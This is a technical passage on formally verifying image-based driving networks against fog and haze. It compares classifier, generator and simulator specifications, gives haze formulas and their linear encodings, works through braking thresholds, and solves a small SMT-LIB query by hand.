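For some conditions, they could not train a usable classifier. The one for detecting vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They think this is because a network discards information its output does not depend on, so the last layers no longer contain it. Fog could pose the same problem. A good driving network should steer the same way in fog as in clear air, and the better it does so, the less information about fog its last layers are likely to contain. An engineer could attach the classifier to an earlier layer, but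 then the solver would have to handle more of the network.

Even a good classifier makes mistakes. If it misses a bend in the road, the proof does not cover that image, whereas a false alarm only makes the solver prove more than it needs to. Cheng and colleagues use γ for the probability that an image shows the condition, such as a bend, and the classifier misses it. They claim only a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network behaved safely on every training image the classifier missed.

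The guarantee can look better than it is because γ measures missed images as a share of all images, not just of those that show the condition. If 1 per cent of images show fog and the classifier misses half of them, γ is 0.005 and the guarantee has a probability of 99.5 per cent, even though the proof leaves out half of the foggy images. For a rare condition, the miss rate among images that show it is more informative than γ.

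### A network that draws the images

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, trained a second network, called a decoder, to draw road images from a few facts about the scene. In their main experiment, these facts were the car's distance d from a lane marking and its yaw angle θ, the angle between the car's heading and the marking. The perception network then estimated the distance from the drawn image. Joined together, the two networks have two inputs and one output, so the property does not mention pixels at all:

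for every d and θ in the range: |estimate(draw(d, θ)) − d| < 0.25 metres.

The correct answer is available for every image, because the decoder used it to draw the image in the first place.

They trained both networks on 10,000 images from AirSim, a driving simulator, after reducing each image to 16 × 16 pixels. They divided the range of distances and angles into 400 cells and gave the cells to dReal, an SMT solver that can handle smooth activation functions. dReal proved the property in 218 cells and could not decide 126. The remaining 56 contained counterexamples. The run took 208 hours, with up to five cells in progress at once.

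Each counterexample consists of a distance and a yaw angle, so an engineer can see where the network fails without looking at the picture. The network failed close to the marking when the angle was negative, and about 3 metres away from it when the angle was positive.

Another of their experiments came closer to poor visibility. They cut gaps of varying width into the lane marking and gave the decoder a third input, z, with no meaning assigned in advance. During training, z came to control the width of the gap. Verification was harder. Even with a tolerance of 0.5 metres and a revised perception network, they obtained proofs in only 89 of 242 cells and found counterexamples in 88. In principle, a decoder could learn fog in the same way from foggy images, without anyone writing a formula for it.

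*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to an aircraft taxiing along a runway. (Guy Katz, not Sydney Katz, led the work on Reluplex.) Their generator drew images of 8 × 16 pixels from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two inputs with no assigned meaning. They used the generator inside a control loop to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from many starting positions.

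They also introduced a way to measure what a generator leaves out. For each training image, an optimisation program finds the closest image that the generator can produce for the same position and heading. A distance of 1 equals the change from turning one white pixel black. The generator's recall is the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance of an image it can produce.

The measure confirmed a problem the researchers had already seen in the images. They had trained two generators small enough to verify. One was trained mainly to copy the output of a larger generator, and its images were close to the training data. The other was trained to fool a network that distinguishes generated images from real ones, and it seemed to draw only the stretches of runway between the dashes of the centreline. A proof based on that generator would not cover images in which a dash is clearly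 visible, and an UNSAT answer would not show that they were missing.

A generator can also produce unrealistic images. The chosen generator often produced images with visible defects near the limits of its two unassigned inputs, so the researchers narrowed the range of those inputs from ±1 to ±0.8. Otherwise, the solver might have returned counterexamples unrelated to runways.

Size is the main practical obstacle, because the solver has to analyse the generator as well as the network under test. The images in these experiments had 256 and 128 pixels. A generator that can produce a convincing image of a foggy street would be far larger than either of the generators used.

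### A simulator as the specification

A generator trained on simulator images only imitates the simulator. Girard-Satabin and colleagues proposed putting the simulator itself into the query. They named the approach CAMUS, for "Certifying Autonomous deep Models Using Simulators". A simulator is a function g that turns a list of settings s into an image g(s). The settings may include the number and positions of pedestrians, the weather and the shape of the road. A property then has the form

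for every s: Φ(s, network(g(s))),

where Φ is the requirement. It might be that whenever s places a stopped car within 40 metres, the brake output is at least τ. "A stopped car ahead" is now a condition on a few numbers in s, and the simulator determines what it looks like in pixels.

One recommendation is to verify the perception network separately from the controller, which makes the driving decisions. The perception network must recover the relevant settings from the image to within some tolerance. If the traffic rules change, only the proof about the controller's decisions needs repeating.

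Their example is much simpler than a road. The "simulator" is a short script that places white one-pixel obstacles on a black square image. A small network has to output "change direction" if an obstacle is in the bottom half of the image, called the danger zone, and "no change" otherwise. This gives two properties, one against missed obstacles and one against false alarms.

To hand the problem to a solver, they wrote a program called ONNX2SMT. It reads a network in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and writes it out in SMT-LIB, the language that most SMT solvers accept. Every weight becomes an exact fraction. One weight in their sample is −5585077/33554432, or about −0.166, so the translation itself introduces no rounding. The user then adds the rest by hand. For the property against missed obstacles, this amounts to three statements:

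- Every pixel equals 0 or 1.
- At least one pixel in the danger zone equals 1.
- The score for "change direction" is lower than the score for "no change".

UNSAT means that the network never misses an obstacle in any image the script can produce.

The 2019 paper deferred its detailed results. *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, a project page from the French computer science laboratory LRI, lists successful proofs for images of 3 × 3, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 pixels. The two smaller sizes don't need a solver, because there are only 512 black-and-white images of 3 × 3 pixels and about 34 million of 5 × 5. There are about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ of 7 × 7, and running the network on all of them would take almost 18 years at a million images per second.

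The example also avoids the original difficulty, since an obstacle is by definition a white pixel. A realistic simulator renders a car with textures, shadows and reflections, and somebody would have to write all of these as constraints. Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no easy way to do this. *Trusted AI new advances in the formal validation of neural networks* (2020), an announcement from the French research institute CEA List, still described a full-scale system as the next stage.

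### Which real images would a proof cover?

Suppose that each method works as intended and the solver answers UNSAT. The proofs would cover very different sets of images.

| Method | Images covered by the proof | Real photographs among them | Measure of what is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast (Kouvaros and Lomuscio; Mohapatra and colleagues) | One photograph at every setting in the range | The original and hardly any others | None |
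| Learned classifier (Cheng and colleagues) | Every image that the classifier flags and the monitor accepts | Possibly a great many | γ, with no value reported |
| Learned generator (Serrano and colleagues; Sydney Katz and colleagues) | Every image the generator can draw | Hardly any | Distance from the training images |
| Simulator (Girard-Satabin and colleagues) | Every image the simulator can produce | Hardly any | None |

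Hardly any photographs fall inside the region, even when the generator or simulator produces convincing pictures. Sensor noise alone is enough to put a photograph outside it, even if the photograph looks identical to a generated image.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio's method includes a partial remedy. After applying the formula, it lets every pixel differ from the calculated value by up to a fixed amount ρ, which adds two inequalities per pixel. They added this for movements of less than a pixel, but it would cover sensor noise too. Sydney Katz and colleagues planned to combine generated images with noise in future work, and their recall measure shows how much noise a proof would have to allow. If 95 per cent of a set of photographs lie within some distance of a generated image, a proof that includes everything within that distance covers that 95 per cent. But allowing this noise makes every pixel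 a free input again, which loosens the bounds.

The learned classifier does not have this problem, because it works directly on real photographs. However, a car with the classifier could get much the same protection from a simple alarm that goes off whenever the classifier reports a right-hand bend and the network steers far left. The proof's advantage is that engineers know before the car drives that this alarm can only go off if the monitor has also given a warning.

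A simulator can cover far more scenes than a single photograph, but Girard-Satabin and colleagues note that its images must be realistic and sufficiently varied. A solver cannot check either requirement, so someone has to compare the simulated images with real ones. No one had yet done this for fog. None of these experiments used fog as the test condition, and Sydney Katz and colleagues left other weather to future work.

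## Haze written as a constraint, from 2021

The simplest formula for haze mixes every pixel of a clear photograph with one colour. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, gave this formula to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to find out how much haze an image classifier tolerates. If x is a pixel's value in the clear photograph, C is the colour of the haze and ε is the fog strength, the pixel's value in the hazy image is

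x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC.

As ε rises, every pixel moves towards C and the contrast shrinks, until at ε = 1 the whole image is the colour C. With C = 0.8 and ε = 0.4, a dark car goes from 0.1 to 0.38 and the road behind it from 0.4 to 0.56, so the difference falls from 0.3 to 0.18. In a colour photograph, each pixel has three values, and so does C.

### The query and the search for a threshold

Paterson and colleagues extended Marabou so that it accepts the haze formula together with the network. For one photograph and an upper limit p on the fog strength, their query has four groups of constraints:

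- The output scores are what the network computes from the hazy image.
- 0 ≤ ε ≤ p.
- Every pixel of the hazy image equals (1 − ε)x + εC.
- At least one wrong label scores as high as the correct one, or higher.

UNSAT means the network outputs the correct label at every fog strength up to p. For a network that controls the brakes, the last group would become the single line brake(x) < τ.

Engineers usually want to know the smallest fog strength at which the network makes a mistake. DeepCert finds it by binary search, starting with limits of 0 and 1 and running the query with p halfway between them. UNSAT raises the lower limit to p, and SAT lowers the upper limit to p. After nine queries the limits are 1/512 apart, just under the tolerance of 0.002 that Paterson and colleagues chose.

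DeepCert can also run this search with ordinary tests, which is much faster but less reliable. Each test runs the network only on the image with fog strength exactly p, so a correct label doesn't rule out a failure at some lower strength. The search may then move up past the first failure and stop at a later one. This can't happen with the solver, because the search moves up only if the solver finds no failure at any strength up to p.

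### Speed signs in haze

The main experiment used 32 × 32 pixel images of seven kinds of German speed limit sign. Paterson and colleagues trained two small networks, two larger ones and two convolutional ones. On clear images, the small networks labelled 82 and 85 per cent correctly, the larger ones 87 per cent each and the convolutional ones almost 99 per cent.

The ranking of the networks changed as fog strength increased. Of the two convolutional networks, the one that was slightly better on clear images fell behind at fog strengths above about 0.7. Of the four simpler networks, the one that was best on clear images lost its lead in even a little haze. Paterson and colleagues suggest that a system with a separate haze sensor could switch between networks.

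Haze seemed to have almost no effect on the classification of one kind of sign. At ε = 1, haze turns every photograph into the same flat image, so a network has to give them all the same label, and both convolutional networks happened to output the label for that sign. Similarly, a network that happens to brake hard when shown a flat grey image would satisfy the minimum-braking property in the thickest fog.

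The solver checked only the two small networks, 1A and 1B, on 30 images of one kind of sign. For each image, Paterson and colleagues looked for the smallest fog strength that causes an error. They also looked for the smallest δ that causes one, where δ is the radius of the ball of pixel changes used in local robustness. A higher value of either means a more robust network. They published six of the images as examples.

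| Image | Smallest δ, 1A | Smallest δ, 1B | Smallest fog strength, 1A | Smallest fog strength, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.764 | 0.713 |
| 15 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.760 | 0.810 |

For image 4, network 1B withstands pixel changes three times as large as 1A does, but 1A withstands more haze. The numbers for image 52 show the same reversal, although the paper's text describes it the other way round. For the other four images, the two networks have the same δ, but their haze thresholds differ by up to a factor of two.

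Part of this comes from the coarse search. The values of δ correspond to one, three and five steps of 1/512, so two networks with equal values may still differ a little. The six images were also selected, so they show that the two measures can disagree but not how often.

### What the proofs added

The solver and the tests gave the same haze threshold for all 30 images, but the solver's result covers more fog strengths. For image 4, the tests covered about nine strengths, whereas the solver proved that network 1A gives the correct label at every strength up to about 0.62.

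The one published exception came from a second experiment, with small CIFAR-10 photographs. For a picture of a truck, testing gave a threshold of 0.365 and Marabou gave 0.0723. The network labelled the picture an automobile at 0.0723, 0.1 and 0.15, a truck at 0.18 and 0.2, and a bird at 0.365. The test-based search must have found a wrong label at 0.5 and a correct one at 0.25, then tried only values above 0.25, so it could not find the failures at lower values.

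Paterson and colleagues correctly conclude that guarantees require formal verification, but their example mostly shows a weakness of binary search. The early failure extends over at least 0.07 of the fog range, so twenty evenly spaced tests would have found it. A photograph of this size has fewer than 800,000 distinct hazy versions, so running the network on all of them would also have been feasible.

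The solver also checked only weak networks. The two in the CIFAR-10 experiment labelled fewer than half of the clear photographs correctly. The convolutional networks, which someone might use in practice, were tested but not checked with the solver.

### From fog strength to visibility in metres

A fog strength of 0.623 means little to a driver or a road authority, who describe fog by how far one can see. The standard optical model of daytime fog, known as Koschmieder's law, provides the conversion. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used it to add fog to 20,550 photographs of city streets:

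I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

J is a pixel's value in clear air and I is its value in fog. A is the atmospheric light, the colour of the fog itself, which comes from daylight that the droplets scatter towards the camera. The transmission t is the share of the object's own light that reaches the camera. It falls with the distance d at a rate set by the attenuation coefficient β. For a single distance, this is the DeepCert formula with C = A and ε = 1 − t.

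Visibility is the distance at which t has dropped to 0.05, so that an object keeps only 5 per cent of its contrast. Writing V for visibility and solving exp(−βV) = 0.05 gives β = 2.996/V. For a visibility of 100 metres:

- β = 2.996/100, or about 0.03 per metre.
- An object 50 metres away has t = exp(−0.03 × 50), or about 0.22.
- Its fog strength is ε = 1 − 0.22 = 0.78.

In the same fog, ε is 0.26 for an object 10 metres away and 0.95 for one 100 metres away. Published values of β are worth checking against the stated visibility. *Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) starts from the same visibility of 100 metres but gives β as 0.0375, which corresponds to 80 metres.

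A haze threshold can also be converted to a visibility, but only if the distance to the object is known. If the sign in image 4 stood 50 metres away, network 1A's threshold of 0.623 would correspond to a visibility of about 154 metres, and 1B's threshold of 0.525 to about 201 metres. If the sign stood 20 metres away, 1A's threshold would correspond to a visibility of about 61 metres.

A single ε suits a close crop of a traffic sign, because the whole sign is at nearly the same distance, but not a road scene, where it applies as much fog to the bonnet as to the horizon. The optical model is limited too, because it assumes that the fog is equally dense everywhere and that the atmospheric light is constant across the image, which Sakaridis and colleagues consider generally valid only by day.

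The colour of real fog is easier to determine. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 daytime photographs of fog from two collections. In both, the fog was close to neutral grey, with an average brightness of 0.64 in one and 0.86 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. These make a reasonable first range for C, but because they are averages, some real fog must be darker than 0.64 and some may be brighter than 0.86.

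A formula that fits the pixels well may still be a poor substitute for fog, because a network can react differently to it than to a simulator's own fog. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) found this for steering in *Testing Between the Test Cases*.

### What keeps the encoding linear

An exact solver for ReLU networks needs linear constraints and choices between cases. The mixed-integer method of Tjeng and colleagues requires the set of altered images to be a union of polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides.

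Haze with one fog strength and a fixed colour easily meets this condition. The formula can be rearranged as

x′ = x + ε(C − x),

where x and C are known numbers and ε is the only unknown. All the hazy versions of a photograph lie on a straight line between the clear image and the flat one. The formula also needs no extra ReLUs to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, unlike the brightness and contrast formulas, because a mixture of two permitted values is always permitted.

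If the colour may vary as well, the term εC is a product of two unknowns, and the constraint is no longer linear. A substitution solves this. Let u stand for εC and write

x′ = (1 − ε)x + u, with εC_min ≤ u ≤ εC_max.

Both lines are linear in ε and u, and they describe exactly the same images as before. For any ε above 0, dividing u by ε gives a colour between C_min and C_max. At ε = 0, u must be 0 to satisfy the inequalities, which is correct because a clear image doesn't depend on the haze colour. Suppose C may lie between 0.64 and 0.86 and the solver returns a counterexample with ε = 0.5 and u = 0.4. The haze colour is then 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Grey haze needs one u for the whole image, and coloured haze needs one each for red, green and blue.

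The inequalities have to link u to ε. If u had its own range from 0 to 0.86, the region would include images with no haze in which every pixel is 0.86 too bright. Until recently, some tools could not accept such a link. Verifiers in the field's annual competition read queries written in VNN-LIB. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists linear arithmetic constraints among those that the first version of VNN-LIB could not express. That version had no formal grammar, so tools differed in what they accepted. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a new version whose grammar includes sums and products of inputs.

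Substitution would also work for contrast, which Paterson and colleagues tested but did not encode for the solver. Their contrast formula, (x − 0.5ε)/(1 − ε), divides by an expression containing the unknown ε. Substituting k = 1/(1 − ε) gives 0.5 + k(x − 0.5), which is linear in k. The solver would then need two ReLUs per pixel to cut the result off at 0 and 1.

Haze that depends on distance is harder to encode. In a road scene each pixel has its own d, and the natural unknown is β, which all the pixels share. The fog strength at a pixel is 1 − t, where t = exp(−βd). No finite list of linear constraints reproduces this curve exactly, but an engineer can enclose it between straight lines. A line joining two points on the graph of t lies above the curve between them, and every tangent lies below it. Requiring each pixel's t to stay between such lines gives a region with flat sides that contains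 all the true foggy images and some that the formula can't produce.

For an object 50 metres away and β between 0 and 0.03, the upper line is as much as 0.14 above the true value of t. Splitting the range of β in half reduces this largest gap to 0.05, and splitting it into four equal parts reduces it to 0.015, but the solver has to handle each part separately.

An UNSAT answer for the enclosure is still a proof, because the enclosure contains every true image. A SAT answer may be a false alarm, based on an image in which one pixel has slightly too much fog and its neighbour slightly too little. To check, the engineer computes the true foggy image at the β the solver returned and runs the network on it. If the network passes, the engineer divides the range around that β into finer pieces. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2024) uses piecewise linear bounds of this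 kind for geometric changes to an image, where pixel values also follow curves.

Some tools can compute linear approximations of nonlinear functions themselves. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, supports general nonlinear functions in its branch-and-bound search. The grammar of VNN-LIB 2.0 has no exponential, so an engineer using that format would have to add the fog formula to the network file as an extra layer.

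An engineer can also include distance with less computation by making one foggy image in advance, using the thickest fog of interest and each pixel's own d. The solver then blends the clear image with this one using a single ε. This encoding is exactly linear, but only the two ends of the blend match true fog. Halfway between the clear image and one with a visibility of 100 metres, the blend gives a fog strength of 0.39 at 50 metres and 0.13 at 10 metres. Real fog with the same strength at 50 metres would give only 0.09 at 10 metres, so the blend puts somewhat too much haze on near objects.

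Both methods depend on knowing the distances. Mohamed and Huang estimate them from a single photograph with another neural network. On a standard set of road images, about 81 per cent of that network's estimates were within 25 per cent of the measured distance. If it places a car at 62.5 metres when the car is really at 50, the calculated fog strength at a visibility of 100 metres rises from 0.78 to 0.85. An engineer can allow for such errors by giving each pixel a range of distances, but this widens the gap between the lines.

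### Patchy haze found by gradient search

A falsifier can use the full optical model without any of this work, because it only has to compute hazy images and the direction in which to change them. Gao, Guo and colleagues built one in *AdvHaze* (2021) for four widely used image classifiers, all much larger than the networks Paterson and colleagues verified. Their program estimates the distances in a photograph, starts with A = 0.9 and β = 0.1, and then adjusts both values in ten steps, each in the direction that makes the classifier do worse.

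With a single A and a single β for the whole image, the search caused errors in only 2.9 to 9.1 per cent of cases on the ImageNet collection of photographs, depending on the classifier. When Gao and colleagues let both quantities vary smoothly across the image, as happens in patchy fog under uneven light, the success rate rose to between 96.4 and 99.95 per cent.

The low figures are only weak evidence that the classifiers can cope with uniform haze, since a ten-step search from one starting point can easily miss a failure. With only two unknowns, trying a few hundred combinations would have been a better check. The high figures are much stronger evidence that the classifiers fail under patchy haze, because every success is a concrete counterexample. For nearly all of these photographs, then, no verifier could prove the classifier robust to this patchy haze.

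The figure of 96 in 100 comes from a search for the most harmful pattern among an enormous number of possible ones. Real fog has no tendency to form that pattern, so the figure does not predict how often patchy fog would fool a classifier. The choice of region still matters a great deal, because verifying a network against every smooth pattern may be too strict a test for any network to pass.

### Solving times with one unknown and with four

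The number of unknowns also affects how long a verifier takes. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) used α,β-CROWN instead of an SMT solver to check two properties of a wildfire detector for aircraft, made by Elbit Systems. The network receives two infrared images of 25 × 25 pixels, an earlier one without a fire and the current one, and outputs a confidence score.

One property was monotonicity, meaning that making a fire brighter should not lower the score. Refaeli and colleagues wrote the input as b + s·t, where b is the background, t is the pattern of the fire and s is its brightness, from 1 to 2. Haze with a fixed colour C has the same form, with the clear photograph x as the background and C − x as the pattern. The verifier settled all 2,011 queries within five minutes each, in 226 seconds on average. It proved the property in 1,134 cases and found counterexamples in the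 other 877, so for 44 per cent of the samples a brighter fire could get a lower score. The query compares each brightness only with s = 1, so a score that rises and then falls part of the way back would still pass.

The other property was that the score stays above the alarm threshold however the sensor blurs the fire. The blur function supplied by the sensor's manufacturer was too complicated for the verifier, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a small network to imitate it and placed this network in front of the detector. The small network has four inputs: two for the fire's position within a pixel, one for the width of the blur and one for brightness.

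| Result for blur | Queries | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 548 | 8,014 seconds (2 hours 14 minutes) |
| Counterexample found | 212 | 43.5 seconds |
| Timed out | 1,251 | Stopped after 4 hours |

Refaeli and colleagues give an overall average of 2,188 seconds, which matches their other figures only if each timeout counts as zero seconds. Counting each timeout as four hours raises the average to about 11,100 seconds, or just over three hours. Each blur query also had a graphics processor, while the monotonicity queries ran on one ordinary processor.

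The comparison suggests that haze with one unknown should be manageable for a network of this size, about 92,000 weights. It doesn't show how much harder each extra unknown makes a query, because the blur queries also contained a second network and tested a different requirement.

Using a network to imitate a formula also weakens the proof. The proof covers only the blur that the imitation network produces, whereas an UNSAT answer obtained with lines that enclose the curve also holds for the true formula. Refaeli and colleagues measured the imitation's error on validation samples and found it smaller than the sensor's noise. They have not proved that the error stays that small between the samples, and they plan to verify the imitation network in future work. A network could imitate depth-dependent fog in the same way, but a proof about the fog formula itself would need a proven bound on the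 error over the whole range of β.

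## The minimum-braking property, worked through

The haze formula determines which images the query covers. The query also needs a threshold τ, the lowest brake output that counts as enough. An engineer can calculate τ from the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle.

### From stopping distance to threshold

A car travelling at speed v with constant deceleration a stops after a distance of v²/(2a). To stop within a distance d, it needs a deceleration of at least v²/(2d). At 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a stopped car 50 metres ahead, that is 400/100 = 4 m/s². Suppose the car's maximum deceleration is 8 m/s², and deceleration is proportional to brake output. An output of 0.5 then gives 4 m/s², so τ = 0.5.

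This assumes that the brakes act immediately. If half a second passes between the camera image and the braking, the car covers 10 metres in that time and has only 40 left. It now needs 400/80 = 5 m/s², which raises τ to 0.625. For a delay t and a maximum deceleration a_max, the general formula is

τ = v² / (2 · a_max · (d − v·t)).

The threshold is sensitive to every number in it. Each row below the second changes one thing about the case with the delay.

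| Case | Deceleration needed | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 50 m, no delay | 4 m/s² | 0.5 |
| The same with a delay of 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 0.625 |
| Stopping 2 m short of the obstacle | 5.26 m/s² | 0.66 |
| Wet road, a_max = 6 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 0.83 |
| Obstacle at 40 m | 6.67 m/s² | 0.83 |
| Speed of 25 m/s | 8.33 m/s² | None (above 1) |

In the last row, even full braking is too weak, so no network could prevent the collision. The engineer has to limit the speed or start from a greater distance.

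A network that receives only a camera image has no direct information about the car's speed, so its threshold must suit the highest speed at which the car may meet the scene. If the region contains scenes at several distances, one can apply the threshold for the shortest distance to all of them, or run a separate query for each distance with its own τ. The formula also assumes that the car keeps braking at the same rate until it stops, which a proof about one image cannot establish.

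### A query small enough to solve by hand

The following network is a separate illustration. Its threshold of 0.3 makes the arithmetic easy and has nothing to do with stopping distances.

The image has two pixels. One shows the obstacle and has the value p = 0.1 in clear air, and the other shows the road, with q = 0.5. The fog colour is 0.9, so the haze formula gives

- p = 0.1 + 0.8ε
- q = 0.5 + 0.4ε

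The network has two hidden neurons and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(q − p − 0.1), which responds to the contrast between road and obstacle
- h₂ = ReLU(p − 0.5), which responds to brightness
- y = 2h₁ + h₂, the brake output

In clear air h₁ = 0.3 and h₂ = 0, so y = 0.6. At full fog both pixels are 0.9, which gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0.4 and y = 0.4. The network satisfies the property at both ends of the range.

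To check the fog strengths in between, the engineer writes the query in SMT-LIB, where the operator comes first, so (+ a b) means a + b. The letter e stands for ε, and z1 and z2 are the values that enter the two ReLUs. After declaring every unknown as a real number, the file continues:

```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 e) (<= e 1.0)))
(assert (= p (+ 0.1 (* 0.8 e))))
(assert (= q (+ 0.5 (* 0.4 e))))
(assert (= z1 (- q p 0.1)))
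(assert (= z2 (- p 0.5)))
(assert (or (and (>= z1 0.0) (= h1 z1))
            (and (<= z1 0.0) (= h1 0.0))))
(assert (or (and (>= z2 0.0) (= h2 z2))
            (and (<= z2 0.0) (= h2 0.0))))
(assert (= y (+ (* 2.0 h1) h2)))
(assert (< y 0.3))
(check-sat)
```

The last assertion is the negated requirement. Everything above it describes the fog and the network.

Substituting the pixel formulas gives z₁ = 0.3 − 0.4ε and z₂ = 0.8ε − 0.4. The contrast neuron is active up to ε = 0.75, and the brightness neuron is active from ε = 0.5. Each "or" has two cases, so there are four combinations.

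| h₁ | h₂ | Fog strengths | Brake output y | Where y < 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 − 0.8ε | Above 0.375 |
| Active | Active | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.2 | Everywhere |
| Inactive | Active | 0.75 to 1 | 0.8ε − 0.4 | Below 0.875 |
| Inactive | Inactive | None | – | – |

The last combination is contradictory because it requires ε to be at least 0.75 and at most 0.5. A solver that tries it first has to backtrack. Any of the other three gives SAT, and the solver stops at the first one that works. It might return ε = 0.625, with p = 0.6, q = 0.75, h₁ = 0.05, h₂ = 0.1 and y = 0.2. Putting 0.6 and 0.75 into the network confirms the counterexample.

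The network fails because one neuron responds to contrast and the other to brightness. As the fog thickens, the contrast disappears and h₁ falls, but the brightness neuron compensates only later, when the whole image has become pale. The failure covers half of the range, so testing ε = 0.5 would have found it, but testing only clear air and full fog would have missed it.

A similar gap appeared in agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 250 agents to reach a target in a simple two-dimensional world and picked the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but verification found that each could steer into a wall on some inputs. In another comparison, the same five collided at rates between 0.21 and 0.62 per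 cent, which are low enough that 100 trials can easily include no collisions.

The SAT answer for the toy network gives only one fog strength, so it does not show how far the failure extends. To find out, the engineer can run the query on smaller ranges. For ε from 0 to 0.375, the contrast neuron is always active and the brightness neuron is always inactive, so y = 0.6 − 0.8ε. This is at least 0.3 throughout the range, so y < 0.3 is impossible and the answer is UNSAT. The same reasoning gives UNSAT for ε from 0.875 to 1.

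A SAT result also doesn't show how badly the network fails, because the solver may return a point where y is 0.299, just below the threshold τ = 0.3. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) instead expresses verification as minimising a function that is non-negative whenever the output is acceptable. For braking, this function can be y − τ. The property holds exactly when the function's minimum over the region is at least 0. For the toy network, the minimum is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the brake output is at worst 0.1 too low.

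Time limits are rarely a problem for small ReLU networks. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), Marabou reached a definite result for every query about networks with one layer of ten ReLUs.

### Real numbers and the car's arithmetic

A VNN-LIB query contains only the constraints on inputs and outputs, and the network stays in its own ONNX file. Roy and colleagues explain that the purpose of this separation is to let the solver work on the same file that runs in the deployed system.

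This doesn't remove every difference between the proof and the car. In SMT-LIB, 0.1 means exactly one tenth, but the car's computer stores a nearby binary fraction and rounds after each step. Many solvers also treat networks as functions of real numbers. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows this if the query declares its inputs and outputs with the type "real", and whoever writes the query then accepts that rounding may make the result wrong. One example from Roy and colleagues has almost the same form as the braking query. Its input is between 0 and 1, and its output is at most 0.5.

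For the toy network, rounding matters at ε = 0.375 and ε = 0.875, where the proof gives y = 0.3, exactly the threshold. The car's computer may get a slightly lower value. An engineer can allow for this by proving a slightly higher threshold than the car needs, with a margin larger than the largest possible rounding error.

### Bounds on the same network

Bound propagation can answer some of these questions without case splits. Over the whole fog range, z₁ lies between −0.1 and 0.3 and z₂ between −0.4 and 0.4. Interval arithmetic therefore puts h₁ between 0 and 0.3 and h₂ between 0 and 0.4, which gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 1. The lower bound is useless because this network's output can never be negative.

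Splitting the range into sixteen equal pieces raises the proven minimum to 0.15. On the piece from 0.5 to 0.5625, the lowest value of h₁ is 0.075, at the upper end, and the lowest value of h₂ is 0, at the lower end. Interval arithmetic combines these into a lower bound of 2 × 0.075 + 0 = 0.15, although no single fog strength produces both values. In the middle of the range, the bound for a piece is always too low by 0.8 times the width of the piece, or 0.05 here.

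The bound also depends on the step at which interval arithmetic begins. These calculations treat z₁ and z₂ as functions of ε. If the verifier instead computes a separate interval for each pixel and subtracts one from the other, it loses the connection between p and q as well, and with sixteen pieces it proves only y ≥ 0.10.

For τ = 0.3, the sixteen pieces still divide the range usefully:

- Eight pieces have a lower bound of at least 0.3, so the property holds throughout them. They cover fog strengths from 0 to 0.375 and from 0.875 to 1.
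- Six pieces have an upper bound of 0.25, so the network fails at every fog strength in them. They cover the range from 0.4375 to 0.8125.
- Two pieces, one at each edge of the failure, have bounds of 0.25 and 0.3. The intervals leave them undecided, and one test inside each finds a counterexample.

Linear bounds avoid the loss. Between 0.5 and 0.75 both ReLUs stay active, so each output equals its input and the verifier can add the two formulas:

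y = 2(0.3 − 0.4ε) + (0.8ε − 0.4) = 0.2.

The ε cancels, and the bound is exact. Proving y ≥ 0.19 with intervals would take 80 pieces, and no finite number of pieces would prove y ≥ 0.2.

In this network, linear bounds can cover the whole range of ε in one pass. A ReLU's output is never lower than its input, so y is at least 2z₁ + z₂, which is 0.2 for every ε. This is the bound obtained by giving both lower lines a slope of 1. If both slopes are 0, the bound drops back to 0.

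### A network that always brakes

The constant network y = 1 passes every minimum-braking query, but a car that brakes hard on an open road in fog may be hit from behind. The property must therefore be paired with the upper limit on braking where the road is free. In the toy example, both pixels are 0.5 for a clear road without an obstacle. Then h₁ = ReLU(−0.1) = 0, h₂ = ReLU(0) = 0 and y = 0, so the original network meets any sensible upper limit, such as y ≤ 0.1, but the constant network does not. Because the region is a single image, running a network once is enough to check whether it meets the limit.

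Extending the companion property to fog requires an actual SMT query and some judgement. On an empty road, both pixels follow 0.5 + 0.4ε, the contrast neuron stays at 0, and y = 0.4ε, so the limit of 0.1 holds only up to ε = 0.25. At full fog the output is 0.4, the same as with the obstacle, because the two images have become identical. In thick fog, the toy network therefore brakes because the image is bright, whether or not there is an obstacle.

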